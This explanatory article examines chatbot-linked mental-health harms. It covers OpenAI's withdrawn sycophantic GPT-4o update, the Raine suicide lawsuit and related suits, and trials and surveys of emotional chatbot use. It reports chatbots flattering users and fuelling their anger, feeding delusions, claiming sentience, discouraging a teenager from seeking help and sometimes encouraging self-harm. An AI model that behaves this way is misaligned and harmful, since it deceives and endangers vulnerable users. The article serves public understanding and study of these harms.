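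The Times published its first long report on these users in June. In an excerpt quoted by Longreads (2025), ChatGPT told a man that the world had been built to contain him, but had failed, and that he was waking up. Raicu recalls in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the reporter, Kashmir Hill, ended one of her articles that month by asking how widespread the phenomenon was. A journalist couldn't answer that from a handful of transcripts, and OpenAI published no estimate until late October.

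In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025) reported that experts found the stories from users and relatives troubling and worth studying, but the stories were still anecdotes about what appeared to be a new condition.

Relatives also described a less obvious failure. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) mentions an essay by the mother of a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to die, but it alerted nobody, whereas a human therapist would have had to alert someone. A classifier that looks for harmful replies might not flag that conversation.

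### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's two published accounts of what went wrong both show that favourable aggregate data can lead a company to release a worse product.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concludes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

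OpenAI had reviewed the update in several ways before release. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to come back to this version every day.

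Some expert testers who chatted with the model before release felt it was slightly "off". OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although the company was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. It released the model because the numbers were favourable, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI hasn't reported how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine, so the testers' success here doesn't prove that impressions are generally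 more reliable than numbers.

Users noticed the problem within two days of the release. Many complained publicly about absurd praise, and one got ChatGPT to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions, and it started the full withdrawal the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

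Public complaints exposed the flattery quickly, but they were much less likely to reveal its most serious effects because, as with thumbs-up ratings, people who believed the praise had no reason to object.

Withdrawing the update did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those included the March version. The March version was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

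OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and says it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. But the company was still under pressure to raise usage. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

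### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. Futurism's *Don't Look Away* recounts that he left no note and that his parents searched for clues to why he died. The update that OpenAI withdrew cannot have contributed, because it came out two weeks after his death. OpenAI then restored the March version, which it had first released shortly before he died.

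His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. According to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), they claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked proper warnings, that OpenAI acted negligently and used deceptive business practices, and that these failures caused their son's death. They want damages, age verification, parental controls and the deletion of models built on minors' conversations obtained without proper safeguards.

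The family alleges that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death and took the place of the people around him. According to the complaint, he once wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so somebody would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, and suggested that their chat should be the first place where someone truly saw him.

The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image for risk and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. By March 2025, the family claims, he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and 67% of his conversations touched on mental health.

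The family also alleges that on the day he died, he uploaded a photograph showing his preparations and it scored 0% for self-harm risk, although he had been writing about suicide for months.

These figures are allegations. The complaint describes OpenAI's systems as tracking the danger in real time, but it attributes the 0% score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. The family's lawyers could therefore have run at least some of the material through it after his death. If so, the scores would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not that OpenAI had a record of the danger while he was alive.

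Ostrovsky (2025) reported that the amended complaint, filed in October 2025, also accuses OpenAI of having relaxed its safeguards. Until May 2024, the family alleges, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. New guidelines then required it to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and stay in the conversation. The old rule may not have been safer, because a refusal could leave a suicidal person with only "I can't answer that" as a reply, but a chatbot that stays in the conversation has to remain safe throughout.

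According to the complaint, OpenAI had mostly tested GPT-4o with single prompts, and the model scored 100% on one measure of handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it with longer dialogues, it scored 73.5%. The newer test may have been harder in other ways. Still, on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is and fail to block content they should.

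### OpenAI's answer

In a court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the teenager's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also cited his statements to the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

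Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also argued in the filing that the teenager had broken its terms of use, which forbid asking for advice about suicide, and that his "misuse" had caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI also claimed he had told ChatGPT that he had asked people he trusted for help and been ignored. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and objected that the teenager had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

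OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

### Detecting danger and acting on it

OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals is compatible with the family's 377 flagged messages. It also supports part of the family's case, because ChatGPT probably would not have told a teenager to seek help so many times unless his messages had prompted it. The two sides disagree mainly about what OpenAI should have done and whether that would have saved him.

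If OpenAI's systems recorded the signals as the family alleges, the problem was that the company did not act on them. The family claims that OpenAI never stopped a conversation with him, although it could have done so or sent his messages to a human reviewer. In August 2025 the company had reviewers for users who planned to hurt others, and those reviewers could refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, saying that this was to respect users' privacy.

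The Times's finding that OpenAI wasn't yet searching for distress is consistent with the family's allegation, because a system can score each message to block certain content without anyone adding up the scores for each user. The family claims that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. At that rate, 20 flags a week would be only about 0.4% of the messages, which might look like noise. But a weekly count for the account would have shown flags increasing at least sixfold in about four months.

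Aggregate analysis like Anthropic's Clio could not have helped him directly, because Anthropic designed its research runs so that analysts can't trace a result to an account. It might have helped indirectly by showing OpenAI earlier that many users were in similar danger. To save a particular person, a company needs a system that can identify the account, and it has to decide whom to tell.

Intervening also has drawbacks. OpenAI later estimated that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, far too many for a small team to review. Some flagged users are writing fiction, and others might stop confiding in anyone if they expected a call to their parents. OpenAI nevertheless now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents who have linked their accounts to a child's. In February 2026 it announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted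 contact for the company to notify.

### The other lawsuits

The Raine case was the first of its kind against OpenAI, but Character.AI had faced a similar suit since October 2024, over the death of a 14-year-old who had become obsessed with a chatbot based on a television character. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and let most of the family's claims proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death.

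Bereaved parents testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) described months in which ChatGPT had coached his son towards suicide. He told the senators that ChatGPT had begun as a "homework helper" (Fortune, 2025).

In November, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them for wrongful death, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Like Adam Raine, many of the plaintiffs had reportedly started by using ChatGPT for ordinary tasks such as schoolwork, recipes or writing.

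Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. In December their estates filed separate suits against OpenAI, both claiming that ChatGPT had fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the son's case because of the mother's case in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in April 2026, ruling only that the two cases could run in parallel.

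California has since combined many of the state cases into one coordinated proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts four new private suits on 14 October 2026 from a legal group that had already filed a dozen. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

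State governments sued OpenAI later, starting with Florida in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a suit on 14 October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was harmful. They cite its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) points out that the eight states did not wait for federal rules on AI. Many of the same claims are now before nine state courts, so judges could reach different conclusions about ChatGPT.

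### Did any log study come first?

The March 2025 study by OpenAI and MIT drew attention to heavy users three months before the Times's first report and five months before the Raine suit. But the finding that these users fared worst came from the trial's questionnaires, and none of the published prompts for the log analysis covered suicidal intent or psychosis.

OpenAI already knew that people could become attached to chatbots. In 2020, users of Replika, a companion app that then ran on OpenAI's technology, were falling in love with their chatbots, and some wrote that they needed the chatbots to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers about suicide and eating disorders. She told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

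The Times described delusions among chatbot users in June 2025, about four months before OpenAI published its first figures on them in October. Anthropic published a study of affective use that same June, but it excluded delusions by design. Anthropic's disempowerment study followed in January 2026. Lawsuits over suicide also came before the companies' research. The Character.AI suit was filed two months before Anthropic published Clio, and the Raine suit, filed ten months after the Character.AI suit, came before OpenAI's figures.

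A milder harm may have first come to light through log analysis. Some people in the disempowerment study sent messages Claude had written and regretted it. Few of them would have called a lawyer or a newspaper, so researchers might never have noticed the pattern without the logs.

The Times's account suggests that OpenAI had not been looking for the problem. Publication dates alone wouldn't show this, since companies may study a problem privately for months before publishing.

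### Could the logs have shown these harms earlier?

Perhaps nobody could have found the harms of 2025 in the logs until someone outside had described them. The cases in the Times reconstruction give this some support. ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits, an accountant in New York that he lived in a simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that his mathematical formula would break the internet. A tool that groups conversations by topic would probably have put them in different clusters.

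A case in the California proceeding raises the same difficulty. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. He believes the chatbot convinced his son that a person of good character was bound to suffer. An analyst who saw those words without the rest of the conversation could easily mistake the sessions for help with philosophy homework.

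The other reading is that the evidence was available, but nobody at OpenAI asked the right question or acted on the answer. By March 2025 the company had already run its emotional classifiers on ChatGPT's logs, so it could have searched for distress. It also had a tool for scoring messages about self-harm. Once it decided to look, it took a sample after GPT-5's release in August and published rates by late October, seven months after the emails arrived.

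The second reading is much more convincing for suicide, because people have written about suicidal feelings to chatbots for as long as chatbots have been available, and searching for those messages required no new concept. For delusions, the first reading is reasonable until March 2025. After that, OpenAI had users' own descriptions of the pattern and could have used them to build a classifier, although it is easier in hindsight to tell which odd emails mattered.

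Chat logs are weak evidence of what caused a death. OpenAI and the Raine family's lawyers have both studied the same teenager's conversations, far more closely than any classifier would, and they draw opposite conclusions about whether ChatGPT was responsible. An earlier log study could have counted users in danger and replies that made secrecy more likely, but not deaths that would not have happened without the chatbot.

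### Severe cases without a rate

Press reports and lawsuits overrepresent the worst cases, while averages across millions of chats can hide them. A reporter needs a striking story and someone willing to tell it, and a lawyer needs a serious injury and a client. Neither source is likely to include people who became slightly lonelier over a year or people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide.

The public also sees only parts of these cases. The Washington Post, as quoted by Currier (2025), noted in December 2025 that the full conversations of the people who had died were not public. Its reporters relied on an analysis shared by the Raine family's lawyers to trace how Adam Raine's use escalated. OpenAI also chose which details to include in its court filing. Companies' studies have a similar problem. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, warns that firms are more inclined to publish findings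 that reflect well on them.

Journalists established before any company did that delusions could arise in chatbot conversations, which takes only one well-documented case to prove. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Dividing 50 by 800 million weekly users gives a rate of one in 16 million, but that mostly reflects how many people a few reporters could find and interview, so it is a poor estimate of how common such crises are.

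OpenAI estimates that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure more than 11,000 times larger. It includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT and people whom the classifier flagged by mistake. The number of people ChatGPT made worse could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

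## Evidence from outside company logs

Claude's logs could show that the nurse in Leeds found Claude easier to talk to than people, but not whether the nurse would have gone to dinner with the colleague without Claude. In a randomised trial, researchers give similar groups of people different chatbots, or none, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot. In a survey, they can count people instead of conversations, and include people who use several chatbots or have stopped using them. A donated transcript can cover months of one person's use, and researchers can read every word. If outsiders had access to company data, they could check the company's figures.

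### The MIT and OpenAI trial

OpenAI's joint study with the MIT Media Lab included a trial that 981 people completed (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). Participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also gave each person one of three tasks: discussing a personal topic each day, such as what the person felt grateful for; discussing an impersonal topic each day, such as how historical events shaped technology; or talking about anything they chose. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

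Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), socialising with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5). Emotional dependence, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, averaged only 1.45 after the first week.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small differences between the groups. For example, people who used voice mode ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The revised version reports no significant effect of mode or task on any of the four outcomes.

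The original analysis compared people who had spent equal time with ChatGPT, which can undo the benefit of random assignment. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people who typed averaged 4.4, so someone who spent six minutes a day was typical of the voice group but unusually keen for the typing group. If keen users tend to be lonelier, this comparison would make typing look worse than it was.

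Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The association was strongest for dependence and appears in both versions of the paper. This result, often cited in news reports and later studies, doesn't establish that long use harmed anyone, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and turn to ChatGPT more, and his answers would look the same as if ChatGPT had made him lonely. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the trial, but that doesn't account for later changes like his. To test the effect of time, researchers could randomly assign some heavy users a daily limit or reminders to take a break.

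Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this. Most participants also used ChatGPT very little. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. If 0.15% of participants had developed the heightened attachment that OpenAI looks for in its logs, that would be one or two people.

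### Does talking to a chatbot change what people want?

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined whom participants in the same trial would choose to talk to about personal issues. Over the 28 days, participants' preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

Two shorter experiments give stronger evidence of causation. Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The person was always a stranger, so the result may not apply to a choice between ChatGPT and a close friend.

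People who had wanted an AI and got one rated the conversation better than people who talked to a stranger did. People who had wanted a human but got the AI mostly rated it no better than strangers were rated. A language model that scored the AI's replies for empathy found no difference between the two groups that got the AI. These groups experienced the replies differently, which a company with only the transcripts would have missed.

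*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of the open model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions by adjusting the model's internal activity, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional subjects or UK politics.

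The warmer versions put people in a slightly better mood than the colder ones (about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale), but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, the warmer versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). This matters for Anthropic's sentiment score because it is experimental evidence that people can feel better after each conversation and be no better off a month later.

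The warmer versions did increase attachment. People felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, both by 6 points out of 100. The effect was largest for a moderately warm version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth.

After a month, people who discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have done harm, because people in a separate study who had only one conversation had about the same emotional health a month later as those who discussed emotional subjects all month. The people who discussed politics were doing better than both groups. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that could be better spent, but they did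 not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

They also report that 23% of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, meaning that they grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the model less. However, sadness grew for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version of the model instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional subjects, it was one more for every 11.

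### Trials that compare chatbots with other activities, and a year of follow-up

A few trials compare a chatbot with something else. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Returning to a chatbot every day is therefore weak evidence of an unhealthy attachment.

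Chatbots built to support mental health can help, at least in the short term. In a six-week trial at several universities, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that a well-being app helped students maintain positive feelings such as calm. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so there were few long-term data.

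*Living with AI Companions*, the longest study of companion users, is observational. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensely, or confided in them more, tended to continue doing so, and these continuing users reported lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the association with lower well-being.

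Chatbots may have displaced friends, but the study measured time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people who became depressed could instead have withdrawn from their friends first and kept talking to the chatbot because it was still there. The associations are also small. The standardised coefficient was −0.17 from intensity of use to time with people and about 0.14 from time with people to well-being, which multiply to roughly −0.02. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return, and those worst affected may have been either more or less likely than others to drop out.

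### Reading whole transcripts

For their study of delusional spirals, Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Some of these people answered a survey for those who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and others came through journalists or a support group called the Human Line Project. The team labelled the messages with a language model and also reviewed every log by hand.

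The transcripts show the order of events, which a cluster title leaves out. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Moore and colleagues also found that the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56% of the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. A cluster called "Support users expressing suicidal thoughts" could have contained both kinds of reply.

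Some patterns spanned multiple conversations. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new chat after another and kept revising it. Another began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. If Clio had sampled that user's early conversations, it would probably have grouped them with creative writing, and it could not have connected them to the later ones.

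Reading the full logs also lets researchers check a story against other evidence. Journalists had investigated and confirmed the events in some of the logs. One of the 19 participants had died by suicide.

These logs can't show how common delusional spirals are, or which features of a chat cause them. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, and had no comparison group of ordinary users. They classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but that includes messages that only summarised what the user had said, which counsellors also do. Without the same measurement on ordinary chats, nobody can tell how unusual the figure is. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently.

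*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which examines how users and chatbots reinforce each other's false beliefs, used 390,447 messages from 19 people, many of them from the same support group. They are probably mostly the same people whose logs are discussed above, so the paper's findings should not count as independent confirmation.

For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adults in the United States who were recruited because they used Character.AI, whether or not it had harmed them. Of these, 237 also donated chats containing 464,687 messages. One language model summarised each session and another sorted the summaries, much as in Clio, but here human reviewers could compare the results with the original text. The reviewers agreed with 97% of the summaries and 93% of the labels.

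Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship when they had to pick one main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when they described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words. Of those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the model classed as companionship. Emotional support came up in 80% of sessions and romantic roleplay in 68%, though Zhang and colleagues note that a romantic scene may just be part of a story. Some of the most personal sessions were about childhood trauma, and one user asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent".

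Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensely and confided in them a lot. Overall, though, intense use went with higher well-being, the opposite of what the MIT and OpenAI trial found for time spent. The measures differ, because Zhang and colleagues' scale also covers emotional connection to chatbots and how many of them a person uses. Even so, a company should be wary of treating heavy use alone as a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether companionship lowered people's well-being or unhappy people sought it out.

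Participants in this study also chose which chats to share, had to install a browser extension, and received an extra $20. Only about a fifth of the people surveyed donated chats, and those who didn't may have had either the most intimate chats or the dullest ones.

### Why surveys give much higher figures

In surveys, about a third of people say they use AI for emotional purposes, while Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants, a sample matched to the UK census, about their use over the past year. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers this survey. Enock and Margetts surveyed regular users of language models for *Large Language Models in the UK*, and Moore and colleagues cite several US surveys.

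| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | The same, every week | 8% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | The same, every day | 4% |
| Enock and Margetts | Regular UK users | Personal and emotional support | 31% |
| US surveys cited by Moore and colleagues | Adults | Mental health | 24% |
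| US surveys cited by Moore and colleagues | Adults | Social companionship | 16% |
| US surveys cited by Moore and colleagues | Teenagers | Emotional support | 13% |
| US surveys cited by Moore and colleagues | Teenagers | Regular companionship | 52% |

The surveys and the logs may well describe the same behaviour. Imagine 100 adults who fit the UK results. Four have an emotional conversation with a chatbot every day, four have one a week and 25 have one a month. Together they have about 38 such conversations a week. If the whole group has 1,300 conversations with chatbots in that week, or 13 each, the emotional share is

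$$\frac{38}{1300}\approx 2.9\%$$

A third of these people would tell a survey that they use AI for emotional support, and a company would report that 2.9% of conversations are affective. Both would be right. The four daily users would also account for nearly three quarters of the emotional conversations. (The numbers of conversations are invented to show that the figures can fit together, and the real ones could be quite different.)

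Surveys also cover every chatbot a person uses, while each company has only its own logs. Most of the UK adults who had sought emotional support or company from AI had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an app designed for companionship. Surveys define emotional use more broadly too. Enock and Margetts count talking through problems, which could include a conversation about a difficult boss that Anthropic might class as work.

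The wording of a survey question can change the answer as much as a classifier's prompt can. Zhang and colleagues' study got 11.8% with one question and 51% with another. People may also forget a conversation from ten months ago, or be embarrassed to mention it. Surveys are better than logs for estimating how many people use AI in this way, but respondents can't reliably report how often the chatbot flattered them or missed a sign of danger.

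### Who can check the companies' figures

Anyone can test the prompts that companies publish. A researcher could run OpenAI's "Prefer Chatbot" prompt on WildChat, read the conversations it flags and count the mistakes. This might reveal a badly written definition, but it could not confirm a figure for ChatGPT, because WildChat's users are different and know that their chats will become public. Moore and colleagues have released their own definitions and software, and their results show that such labels can vary in reliability. Their model's agreement with people on whether a chatbot misrepresented its abilities was only 0.08, where 0 is chance. They recommend using the tool to produce broad statistics or to choose messages for people to read.

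Researchers can study chat histories donated by users, as in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, without OpenAI's cooperation. European users have a legal right to their own data, so a company can't simply refuse to provide it. But a few hundred volunteers are too few to confirm a rate as low as 0.15% for all users.

Companies decide who gets closer access to their conversation data. OpenAI gave Shi and colleagues conversation data from the trial. The trial's first paper had 11 authors, four of whom worked at OpenAI. The three outside groups that studied Claude's use in 2026 saw no conversations. None of these arrangements let an outsider draw a new sample from the logs, label it and compare the result with a published figure.

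Moore and colleagues propose that companies deposit anonymised records of harmful events in secure repositories for independent researchers and public health authorities. They want the records to include borderline cases, where use looked worrying but nobody reported harm. Those cases would help researchers learn which warning signs predict harm. Anonymising a long and unusual chat is difficult, though, so access would have to be tightly controlled.

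Reporting laws could force companies to disclose some figures. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office must publish the data. As enacted, the requirement takes effect on 1 July 2027, so no company has had to file a report as of December 2026.

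The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Someone who sees a helpline message 20 times may add 20 to the total, and a company can report fewer referrals because its users are safer, it has reduced false alarms, or it misses more people in danger. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require an independent check of the referral count or require companies to report how many users show signs of delusions or emotional dependence.
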